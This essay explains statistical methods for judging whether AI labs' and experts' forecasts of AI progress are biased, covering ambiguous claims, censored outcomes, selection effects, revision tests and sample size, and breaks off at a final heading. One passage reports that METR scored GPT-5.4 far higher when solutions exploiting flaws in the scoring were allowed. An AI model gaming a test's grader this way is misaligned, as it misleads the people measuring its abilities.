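A revised forecast needs its own row in the dataset. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the length of software task AI could handle by the end of the year. In March she raised it to more than 100 hours. A dataset that kept only her latest number would lose the revision, which is all that Nordhaus's test uses. Repeated forecasts should share a label so that the analyst doesn't count them as independent. For example, Anthropic's website and submission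 describe the same expectation.

### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. At least four readings are reasonable, and the forecast's error depends heavily on which reading is used.

| Reading | Share written by AI | Error near the deadline | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | 20–40% in most businesses, January 2026 | −50 to −70 points | Not by January 2026 |
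| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | About −40 points | Probably around mid-2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025; 90% or more by June 2026 | Small, perhaps zero | Between late 2025 and June 2026 |
| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | About zero | By October 2025 |

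The figures for most businesses come from Fortune (2026), and AI Prophecy Index gives a similar range of 27–41% for production code. The October figures are Redwood Research's estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. The later figures for Anthropic are the company's own.

Merged lines are lines a company accepts into its shared codebase. Anthropic's figure of over 80% probably understates Claude's share, because its records miss some of what Claude writes and because automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines. The true share might therefore have reached 90% by May 2026. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after he made it, and May 2026 was 14 months after.

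Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* uses a looser measure, reporting that 70–90% of code across its teams "is now being written with Claude Code assistance". A programmer who accepts one suggestion has had assistance, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote.

Graders have already disagreed about whether the prediction came true. jessicata marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are the wrong measure. Fortune called it largely true at Anthropic but inaccurate for code overall. Part of Fortune's evidence was that Claude had written almost all of Claude Cowork, but one product is weak evidence about the whole company.

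Amodei's wording best fits the broadest reading, because he was answering a question about jobs and described a "world" in which AI writes 90% of the code. Redwood calls it charitable to apply the remark only to Anthropic. One commenter on jessicata's post doubts that this is even charitable, because companies doing routine programming might use AI for a larger share of their code than a lab doing original work. The forecast was far too fast on the broadest reading. It was also too fast for merged lines at Anthropic, probably by eight months or more. It was roughly right only on the two loosest readings. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the error, but its size could be anything from zero to 70 percentage points.

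A dataset can handle an ambiguous prediction by naming one main reading before anyone looks up the outcome, and recording the strictest and loosest readings alongside it. The speaker shouldn't choose that main reading. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

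### "May" and "could"

Amodei next said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Redwood points out that people often misread this as a forecast. "May" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so the outcome can't show that he was wrong. Whoever builds the dataset should record the statement as a possibility.

The dataset should include statements that something may happen, but the average error should exclude them. The analyst can then rerun the test, counting each of these statements as a forecast that the event will happen. If the labs look biased only in the second run, the apparent bias depends on reading "may" as "will".

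Scoring a possibility as if it were a promise would add errors that the speaker never made. There is still a case for treating statements of possibility more harshly, because listeners remember the date and forget the "may". A lab that said "could" often enough could shorten everyone's expectations without making a testable forecast. The best way to address this is to report how often each lab uses such language, which is a finding in its own right.

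Forecasts that say "as soon as" need a separate rule because they give an earliest date but no deadline. Anthropic's statement that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" would have been contradicted if it had emerged in the summer of 2026, but not if it emerges in 2040.

### Two coders who don't know the speaker

People who think Musk always overpromises will tend to read his vague statements as firm forecasts, while his admirers will tend to read them as musings. At least two people should therefore code every statement separately, from a version with the names of speakers, companies and products removed. Removing names won't always hide the speaker, since anyone who follows AI will recognise Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". But it should help with the many less distinctive statements, and coders can note which speakers they recognised so that the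 analyst can check whether this affected their coding.

The coders also shouldn't know the outcome. Someone who has seen the 50% figure for merged lines can hardly choose a reading of "the code" without thinking about how it affects the verdict. The simplest approach is to have one pair code the statements and another pair judge what happened.

The two coders will disagree, and the analyst should publish how much. Suppose they sort 100 statements by type.

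| | Coder B: forecast | Coder B: goal | Coder B: possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: forecast | 42 | 1 | 7 |
| Coder A: goal | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Coder A: possibility | 8 | 1 | 26 |

They agree on 80. Some of that is luck, because two people who both use "forecast" about half the time will often coincide. Multiplying the coders' rates for each type and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance, which here is 40%. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

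κ = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table is more useful than kappa alone because it shows that 15 of the 20 disagreements are about whether a statement is a forecast or a possibility. The written rule for "may" and "could" evidently needs revision.

Type is only one of the fields to check for agreement. For deadlines, the share of statements that the coders date within a month of each other is easier to interpret than kappa. The analyst should calculate all of these figures from the coding done before the coders discussed their disagreements, since discussion produces agreement whether or not the rules were clear. The analyst can then run the main test once on each coder's version.

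### The collections that already exist

The 2025 edition of jessicata's yearly review, on the forum LessWrong, evaluates 11 predictions and lists more than 60 that are still open. jessicata calls the collection a "convenience sample" and prefers specific predictions about the near future because they resolve sooner. The sources range from Amodei to anonymous accounts on X. Readers check the work in the comments. One pointed out that a prediction dated 2035 was about the decade after transformative AI arrives, and jessicata replaced the entry.

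AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest public predictions". Its 4 September 2026 issue lists 11, five of them settled. Each has a written grading rule, links to archived evidence and a dated history of changes to the verdict, which is better documentation than most academic datasets have. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts blind. They may share much of their training text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Grok is also made by xAI, whose head has a forecast on the list. Forecasts can be dropped between issues, as happened to one about AI agents earning revenue, which was among the 12 in the 15 August issue but is missing from the September one.

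AI Prophecy Index has 56 predictions and 37 background events, but all the predictions come from Cotra, Aschenbrenner and the researcher Carl Shulman, none of whom speaks for a lab. AI helps produce the index's assessments, which come with advice to check the sources. Many of its entries aren't forecasts under the scheme above. One is the opinion that using current models as autonomous agents is riskier than training larger ones, and another is the observation that no lab has promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research.

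So these three sources contain very little about the labs. In jessicata's 2025 edition and the ledger together, the heads of AI labs made only three different settled forecasts: Amodei's on code, Musk's on AI smarter than any human, and Altman's on AI agents joining the workforce. All three are famous, so they may not be typical of what the labs predict. Testing the labs' forecasts will require going back to their documents and interviews and coding every forecast that meets a fixed rule, including mundane ones about gigawatts.

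### Measuring what happened

The other half of the table is no easier to fill in. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Its record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, which Costa selected for the purpose and doesn't present as a census.

Benchmarks can change before forecasts about them resolve. METR measures the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a human, and it has replaced version 1.0 of this measure with version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems that have results on both and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If a lab forecast a doubling every seven months and was exactly right on version 1.0, the same progress would appear as a doubling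 every 5.8 months on version 1.1, and the forecast would seem too slow. This adjustment is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.8-month figure runs from 5.0 to 6.9 months.

In other cases, the size of the adjustment depends on the scale used for the scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. Across six systems with scores on both, a gain of 10 percentage points on MMLU corresponded to a gain of about 13 on MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the scores to log-odds, the gains on the two tests were almost equal. Neither scale is clearly right, so a forecast about MMLU should be resolved using MMLU scores, if anyone still runs the test.

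Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. That maximum can be below 100% because some questions have faulty answers, as Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself*. The maximum distorts the average forecast error. Suppose a lab forecasts a score of 90 on a test whose practical maximum is 93. The actual score can be at most 3 points above the forecast, but it can be up to 90 points below. Averaging many such errors will make forecasters look as if they expected too much.

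METR's measure also has an upper limit. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. That result is enough to check whether the model reached a forecast of 10 hours, but not one of 40.

Even on the same version of a benchmark, one model can have two results. In April 2026, according to AI Prophecy Index, METR estimated a time horizon of 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under its standard rules and 13 hours if it allowed solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring. A forecast that the model would reach 10 hours would be right only under the looser rules. The outcome record needs separate fields for the benchmark version, the exact model, the tools and computing budget it had, and who ran the test.

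Of the 71 substantive results in Costa's record, 52 come from METR's version 1.1. He calculates that this makes the record as concentrated as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. METR documents its limitations unusually well, and Costa isn't criticising it. But if its tasks suited AI better than ordinary work does, all 52 results would be too high, and the forecasts compared with them would look too slow.

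Predictions based on scaling laws are the hardest for outsiders to check, because checking them requires a model's training compute as well as its performance. Only seven of the 62 systems have public figures for both training compute and METR's task length. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model itself, 19 have no compute estimate, including every 2026 release in the record. All 35 open systems have compute estimates, but none has a METR result.

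Costa adds that the labs' private records may be much more complete. A lab may know whether its own forecast came true long before anyone else can tell, and it can choose whether to publish the result. The public knows that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026 only because Anthropic chose to publish the figure.

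## What happens when many predictions are unresolved or hand-picked?

Many of the most important AI forecasts concern events that haven't happened yet. Statisticians call such an outcome censored, because its date is known only to be later than today. An analyst who leaves these forecasts out can make an unbiased forecaster look biased.

Suppose a lab gave its best guess in January 2023 of when each of ten milestones would arrive, and an analyst scores the guesses at the end of 2026. To keep the arithmetic simple, every predicted or actual arrival date is the last day of a year.

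| Milestone | Forecast | Arrival | Error (years) | Happened by end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 2024 | −1 | Yes |
| B | 2026 | 2025 | −1 | Yes |
| C | 2028 | 2025 | −3 | Yes |
| D | 2029 | 2026 | −3 | Yes |
| E | 2025 | 2028 | +3 | No |
| F | 2026 | 2029 | +3 | No |
| G | 2027 | 2028 | +1 | No |
| H | 2028 | 2027 | −1 | No |
| I | 2030 | 2031 | +1 | No |
| J | 2031 | 2032 | +1 | No |

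The ten errors add up to zero, so the lab has no bias. But the analyst knows only the first four arrival dates. Those milestones arrived two years earlier than forecast on average, so scoring only them makes the lab's forecasts look much too late. E and F are already overdue, and their errors would move the average back toward zero, but they can't be calculated until the milestones arrive.

Counting all six as failures would be no better. The lab would have four hits out of ten, and its timelines would look too short, even though four of the six milestones aren't due yet.

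### Early surprises

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that the same problem affects probabilities for events with no set date, such as earthquakes or technical breakthroughs. If the question is whether something will happen by 2030, it can be settled as a yes at any time before then, but as a no only once 2030 arrives. The questions settled before 2030 will therefore include too many yeses, and the forecasters' probabilities will seem too low. If the events are advances in AI, the forecasters will seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

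Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events with random deadlines and a forecaster who knew each event's exact chance of happening in time. He checked the forecaster's calibration at ten successive dates. At the first nine, events happened more often than forecast. The forecaster looked calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

He found the same effect in real forecasts from Metaculus. His data cover 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were known by August 2024. For 35 of those events, the deadline had not yet passed. One question, for example, asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. All 35 events had happened, because a question could not resolve as no before its deadline.

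Lehmann drew the calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against their stated probabilities, with and without the 35 events. Including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points, even though they made up only 1.7% of the events. They couldn't have lowered the curve, because all 35 happened. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but an analyst who downloads the raw data has to do it separately. The distortion could be far larger in a list of AI milestones, where many deadlines are years away.

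Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gives a recent example in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. This is good evidence that researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But a milestone expected in 2054 can appear in a 2026 review only if it came early. If the same researchers predicted far too early a date for something else they expected in the 2050s, nobody will be able to show it for decades.

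Some of Todd's benchmark comparisons have a milder version of this problem. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Because the best score on a test can't go down, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. Timing can't explain a gap as large as 62 points. But in October it was too early to count how many end-of-year forecasts underestimated progress and how many overestimated it.

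### Loud claims

Predictions in public collections tend to err the other way, by overestimating AI's progress. In the 2025 review, jessicata found that this was true of most predictions about that year, but added that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive near-term AI. Similarly, as of September 2026, only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger, which is compiled by looking for the loudest claims, had come true.

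AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get recorded more often. People tend to state views they think others don't hold, so someone who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to say so. Someone who expects human-level AI after 2050 may not mention it when discussing the decades before, so nobody will record a prediction. AI Impacts (2015) also points out that people are more likely to join a field if they think it will progress quickly, a selection effect that applies even to careful experts.

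The distortion can be large even when the whole group is right on average. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2032, and 1,000 people guess its date. Their guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of four years. If only guesses of 2028 or earlier get noticed, a collector will record about 160 of them, and their average will be 2026, which is six years too early.

AI Impacts estimates that the real difference between median predictions in public statements and in surveys is less than a decade. That seemed modest when typical forecasts were for mid-century, but if a lab expects powerful AI within three years, a distortion of even two or three years would equal most or all of that period.

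The invented lab's ten forecasts, whose errors average zero, could therefore lead to two contradictory headlines. An analyst who scores only the four milestones that have happened would report that the lab underestimated progress by two years. A journalist who remembers only the boldest claims, say B, E and F, would report that two out of three failed.

Selection may partly explain why jessicata and Todd reached opposite verdicts within a year. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they looked at different people and different periods, and a burst of progress in 2026 could have made the same forecasters look slower.

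### How to keep the late and the dull forecasts

Lehmann's remedy for early surprises is to score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. In the invented set, this leaves A, B, E and F, and excludes C and D even though the analyst knows exactly how wrong they were. Two of the four predicted events happened by their forecast dates and two didn't, as we should expect if the dates were medians.

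Forecasts for a fixed date are easier to evaluate. "What will the best score be on 31 December 2027?" can be answered on that day, and the forecast's error is equally easy to measure whether progress is slow or fast. But short-horizon questions resolve first. Governments' forecasts were most biased at long horizons, so a test limited to the labs' expired forecasts might miss the worst of any bias.

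Lehmann's example of the long wait is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 had been less than 10%. Nobody can score the full set of forecasts fairly until 2038, though this one may look like a mistake. A forecaster can avoid the wait by giving a probability for each year instead of one total. Similarly, if a lab gives AGI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2032, analysts can begin to score its forecast at the end of 2027.

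Impatience may also affect the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann argue that forecasters who care more about scores they get soon have a reason to exaggerate the chance of early events, because those events would bring a score sooner. Such forecasts really would predict events too early, and excluding the ones whose deadlines haven't passed wouldn't correct this.

Hand-picking remains a problem even after deadlines pass. To avoid it, the analyst needs a complete cohort, meaning every forecast that a speaker or company made in a given period, including forgotten ones. For a lab, the cohort might be every dated forecast in its blog posts, policy papers and executives' interviews from 2023. The analyst should settle the list of documents before looking at outcomes.

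Surveys provide a nearly complete set of predictions, because everyone answers the questions they are asked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* goes through all 32 milestones in one survey of AI experts, including those that hadn't happened, and concludes that the experts got progress "just right". The grading was subjective, but a milestone didn't have to be famous or early to count.

A complete cohort will still contain unresolved forecasts. Survival analysis, which researchers developed for problems such as estimating lifespans when some of the people studied are still alive, can use those too. It asks which average error makes the whole record most likely:

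likelihood = (product of f(e) for milestones that have happened) × (product of S(c) for those that haven't)

Here e is the error on a milestone that has happened, and f(e) is the probability density at that error. For a milestone that hasn't happened, c is today's date minus the forecast date, and S(c) is the probability of an error larger than c. For example, c is +1 for milestone E, which was due at the end of 2025 and is a year overdue, and −5 for milestone J, which isn't due for another five years.

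Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of two years. If the lab is unbiased, E has a 31% chance of still being unresolved and F a 50% chance. If the lab's forecasts are two years too late on average, as the four early arrivals suggest, those chances fall to 7% and 16%. J hardly matters, since it would probably still be unresolved either way. The mean that makes the full record most likely is −0.4 years, which is much closer to the true value of zero than the −2 years estimated from the resolved milestones alone.

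The method requires the analyst to assume a shape for the distribution of errors. The analyst must also assume that every milestone will eventually happen and that errors on different milestones come from the same distribution. Lehmann notes that survival analysis usually studies a population, such as people or machine parts, while forecasts can concern completely unrelated events. Pooling ten coding benchmarks seems reasonable, but pooling a coding benchmark with a revenue target and AGI is harder to defend.

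### Do the dates keep moving the same way?

The Nordhaus test, which checks whether earlier revisions predict later ones, doesn't require a known outcome, so analysts can already apply it to predicted dates for AGI. A predicted date that moves later every year for six years looks suspicious. If revisions are independent and equally likely to go either way, six in a row will go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

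However, a forecaster can rationally push a date back. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without it, the chance by 2030 should fall to 30/80, or 37.5%, and the median date should move beyond 2030. If an event has the same small chance every year, its expected date moves back a full year for each year it doesn't happen, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. This is censoring again, since a date can keep slipping only if the event hasn't happened. A receding date is evidence of bias only if it recedes faster than the forecaster's earlier probabilities imply. If the date moves earlier while the event still hasn't happened, there must be some other explanation, such as good news about progress.

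Surveys of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and an earlier survey, provide the longest series. The dates are those by which the combined answers gave the forecast event a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Machines better than people at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
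| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Neither series shows a predicted date that keeps moving later. The date in the first barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year. The date in the second moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Two revisions per series are too few to show whether forecasters habitually shift their dates or were reacting to news, which included the launch of ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

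The predictions for individual tasks moved differently. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents have since predicted later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. Taken alone, this count overstates the evidence that the original dates were too early and that researchers were slow to admit it. Part of the shift would have happened anyway as years passed without the tasks being done, and the 18 tasks aren't independent, because a general change of mood would shift all their dates.

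Question wording also affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. Changing the mix of versions between surveys could therefore produce a large apparent revision even if nobody changed their mind. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues tested the 2022–23 change using only people who saw the first version, and it was still significant.

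Different people answered each survey, whereas the panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mostly stays the same. Despite its title, the update's only repeated long-term question is about how important AI will be by 2040, not about a date. Panelists answered on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, it rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

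That is a single revision, so it can't show drift. If the next few revisions also go up, the panel will look slow to react. The update's median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, were the first on that question. They can't be treated as revisions of the researcher survey's 2047 date, because the panel was predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

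Metaculus has a much longer record. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since August 2020, and the community's median date has recently moved both earlier and later.

| When recorded | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Between mid-May and October 2026 | November 2030 |

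The October 2025 figure appeared alongside a companion question about a weaker kind of AI, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The February and March 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that saves copies of web pages. The last figure comes from Metaculus.

The community's predicted date moved three years later in 2025, then almost all the way back in 2026. This sequence fits over-reaction at least as well as slow reaction. The three consecutive moves towards an earlier date in 2026 might suggest slow reaction, but two of them were only a few months. On the weaker question, according to The Decoder, the date once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. By October 2025 it had moved later, to October 2027. A proper test would use the full history at regular intervals, since five scattered readings can easily miss a reversal.

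Even then, the test would apply to a changing group of forecasters. Metaculus had about 1,500 forecasters on the general AI question in February 2025 and 1,900 in the latest reading. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) warns that an aggregate can move solely because different people are forecasting. An analyst can avoid this by tracking the same individuals over time.

### Lab leaders' moving dates

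Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human seem likely to fail the test. In 2024 he said it would probably happen in 2025. In a 2025 statement that jessicata collected, he said it might happen that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". In January 2026 he still named 2026 but gave 2027 as the latest date. The passage of time doesn't justify this last change, because someone who was sure it would happen by the end of 2026 would have assigned no probability to 2027.

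The series is suspicious, but it is short. Musk has not always pushed the date back, since he had earlier moved it from 2029 to 2025. The milestone also varied. In 2024 he spoke of AI smarter than any one human, and in 2025 of AI smarter than any human "at anything", which could be a much higher bar. He may also have meant "for sure" only as a figure of speech.

Changed definitions are a bigger problem in Amodei's case. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that in two or three years AI might seem, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person. In March 2025 he predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two to four years. An analyst who codes both as "human-level AI" will record a slip from 2025–26 to 2027–29. But conversing like an educated person is much easier than doing Nobel-level work, so Amodei could have believed both statements all along.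 The second forecast counts as a revision only if it is about the same milestone as the first.

Press reports can also describe revisions that never happened. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, lists news articles that it says got its changes badly wrong.

### When everyone moves at once

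Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all follow the same news. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charts the dates predicted by 15 forecasters, including Amodei and the Metaculus community. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Amodei, and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

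Treating each person's moves as independent would make these patterns look highly significant, but there were really only about three shifts in opinion, and they didn't all go the same way. FutureSearch also had to stretch some people's definitions to make them comparable. The article's most direct evidence of inefficiency is that its author says he feels he knows which way his forecast will move next, because by the logic of the test he should have moved it already.

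Shared news also weakens an argument by Sarma and colleagues, who say that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Although the methods differ, the people using them were all watching the same AI systems improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Even forecasters who try hard to avoid a run of revisions in one direction can produce one. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead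 and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Three moves in the same direction might mean that the group keeps under-reacting. But the biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. The authors inferred an AI-driven speed-up from this estimate, and even under the group's most aggressive model, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening. An efficient forecaster would also have revised a lot after such a surprise. If METR later lowers its estimate, all of the authors will have the same reason to move their dates back.

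## How many forecasts would a fair test need?

An analyst who collects every dated forecast a lab made, and waits for the deadlines to pass, may still have only a handful of errors to work with. To see how little a handful can show, ignore the size of the errors and count their directions. If the lab doesn't lean either way, each error is as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss. The chance that five errors all go the same way, whichever way that is, is

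2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625

and for six errors it is 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031. These are p-values, meaning how often a forecaster with no lean would produce a record at least this lopsided. The method is called the sign test, and it is exact, because the probabilities come from counting coin tosses and hold for a record of any length. At the usual 5% level, five forecasts can never show bias, even if all five were too fast. Six can, but only if they all erred the same way.

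AI Forecast Ledger and jessicata's 2025 review together include three settled forecasts by heads of AI labs. If all three had predicted faster progress than occurred, the p-value would be 0.25.

### A worked example

Respondents to the AI Digest's 2025 survey forecast the best scores on five benchmarks as of the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI published the results. The respondents weren't speaking for labs, but unlike most lab forecasts, theirs had numbers, a fixed date and written rules for resolving them.

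| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

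The four percentage errors average +6.55 points, so the forecasts were too slow on average. Their standard deviation is 12.1, which gives a standard error of 6.0 and a t-statistic of 1.08, below the 3.18 needed for significance at the 5% level with four errors. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from −13 to +26 points, so the respondents could have had a serious bias in either direction, or none.

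RE-Bench uses a different scale, so its error can't be included in the average, but it can be counted in the sign test. Four of the five errors are positive, which gives a p-value of 0.375. Five benchmarks are too few for this test, and that could have been calculated before the survey began.

The errors are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its results, and this change alone moved the average error from 5.0 to 6.55. For FrontierMath, the starting score shown to respondents came from OpenAI's testing, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. The o3 model scored about 25% in OpenAI's testing and 18.7% in Epoch AI's. That gap is as large as the average error the analyst is trying to measure.

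### How large a record would be enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias that really exists. Suppose the bias is d standard deviations of the forecaster's errors, and the analyst wants 80% power at the 5% level. The number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a bias of half a standard deviation, n is about 32. For a quarter of a standard deviation it is about 126, because halving the bias quadruples the number of forecasts. The sign test, which throws away the sizes of the errors, would need about 50 forecasts instead of 32 if the errors follow a bell curve.

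In the survey, half a standard deviation is six points, close to the average error observed. If the respondents had a true bias of 6.55 points, a t-test on four benchmarks would have had about a one in eight chance of detecting it. With errors this spread out, the average error would have had to exceed 19 points, three times the true bias, to be significant. A test on a short record therefore usually misses a moderate bias, and tends to exaggerate it when it does detect one. This is a reason to distrust striking results from small collections of AI predictions, whether they show optimism or pessimism.

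### What economists do with seventeen years of data

Economists who study government budgets also have few forecasts to test, because budgets come out once a year. In *Federal Budget Projections*, Campbell and Ghysels (1995) tested the US president's budget figures with exact tests instead of the usual regressions. They confirmed the bias in spending forecasts that regressions had suggested, but found bias in fewer revenue series. They also found stronger evidence that forecasters had not used all the available information.

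*An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process* (Campbell and Ghysels, 1995), a companion study, shows the method in more detail. It uses 17 annual forecasts for most budget items, from 1976 to 1992. It couldn't go further back because earlier budgets excluded some pension spending. Revising an AI benchmark breaks a series of scores in a similar way.

Besides the sign test, they used the signed-rank test, which ranks the errors by size, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In the survey example, the four percentage errors in order of size are 0.7, −7.1, 12.6 and 20, so the positive ones have ranks 1, 3 and 4, which total 8 out of a possible 10. If every error were equally likely to have been positive or negative, a total at least this lopsided would occur 37.5% of the time. The signed-rank test uses more of the data than the sign test. If the errors follow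 a bell curve, it needs about 34 forecasts, compared with 32 for the t-test.

Campbell and Ghysels checked these tests on simulated records of 20 errors. When the errors followed a bell curve, the signed-rank test had almost as much power as the t-test. When the last five errors were four times as spread out as the first fifteen, the t-test had little power and the other two tests had considerably more. AI forecasters could easily have a record like that, with a few calm years followed by a year of large surprises.

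The signed-rank test assumes that errors are symmetric around their median. When Campbell and Ghysels simulated lopsided errors, both the signed-rank test and the t-test too often found bias where there was none. Forecasts of benchmark scores near their ceiling will also have lopsided errors. The sign test remains valid with such errors, but it tests the median error instead of the average.

That difference can change the conclusion. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals scored better on 64% of them, which would be significant at the 1% level in a sign test. But many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were too close to show which team was better.

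For Canada, the sign test found biased forecasts of income security spending and corporate tax. Regressions had flagged several more items, including the deficit. Campbell and Ghysels concluded that there was little reason to worry about the finance department's forecasting, though they said a longer sample would have let them be more assertive. Their conclusion seems too generous, because with 17 errors the sign test finds bias only if at least 13 go the same way. It would detect a fairly large bias, half a standard deviation, only about 36% of the time.

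Both studies extend the sign test to test for efficiency. The analyst multiplies each error by a variable the forecaster knew at the time, centred so that it takes both positive and negative values, and counts the signs of the products. For a lab, the variable could be +1 when it was raising money and −1 when it wasn't.

A bias that changes over time is harder to detect than a constant one. The economist Ericsson studied US agencies' one-year forecasts of federal debt from 1984 to 2012. Standard tests, which are designed to detect a constant bias, typically found none. A method that allows the bias to differ from year to year found large biases, particularly at turning points in the business cycle. But that method needs enough ordinary years for the unusual ones to stand out, and labs haven't been forecasting for that long.

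Bootstrapping can't make up for a short record. The analyst draws many new samples from the observed errors, with replacement, and sees how much the average varies. This avoids assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, but samples drawn from the survey's four errors can never contain a miss larger than 20 points. The simplest bootstrap interval for the average error runs from about −3 to +16, which is misleadingly narrow at half the width of the t-test interval.

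### Why thirty forecasts may be worth two

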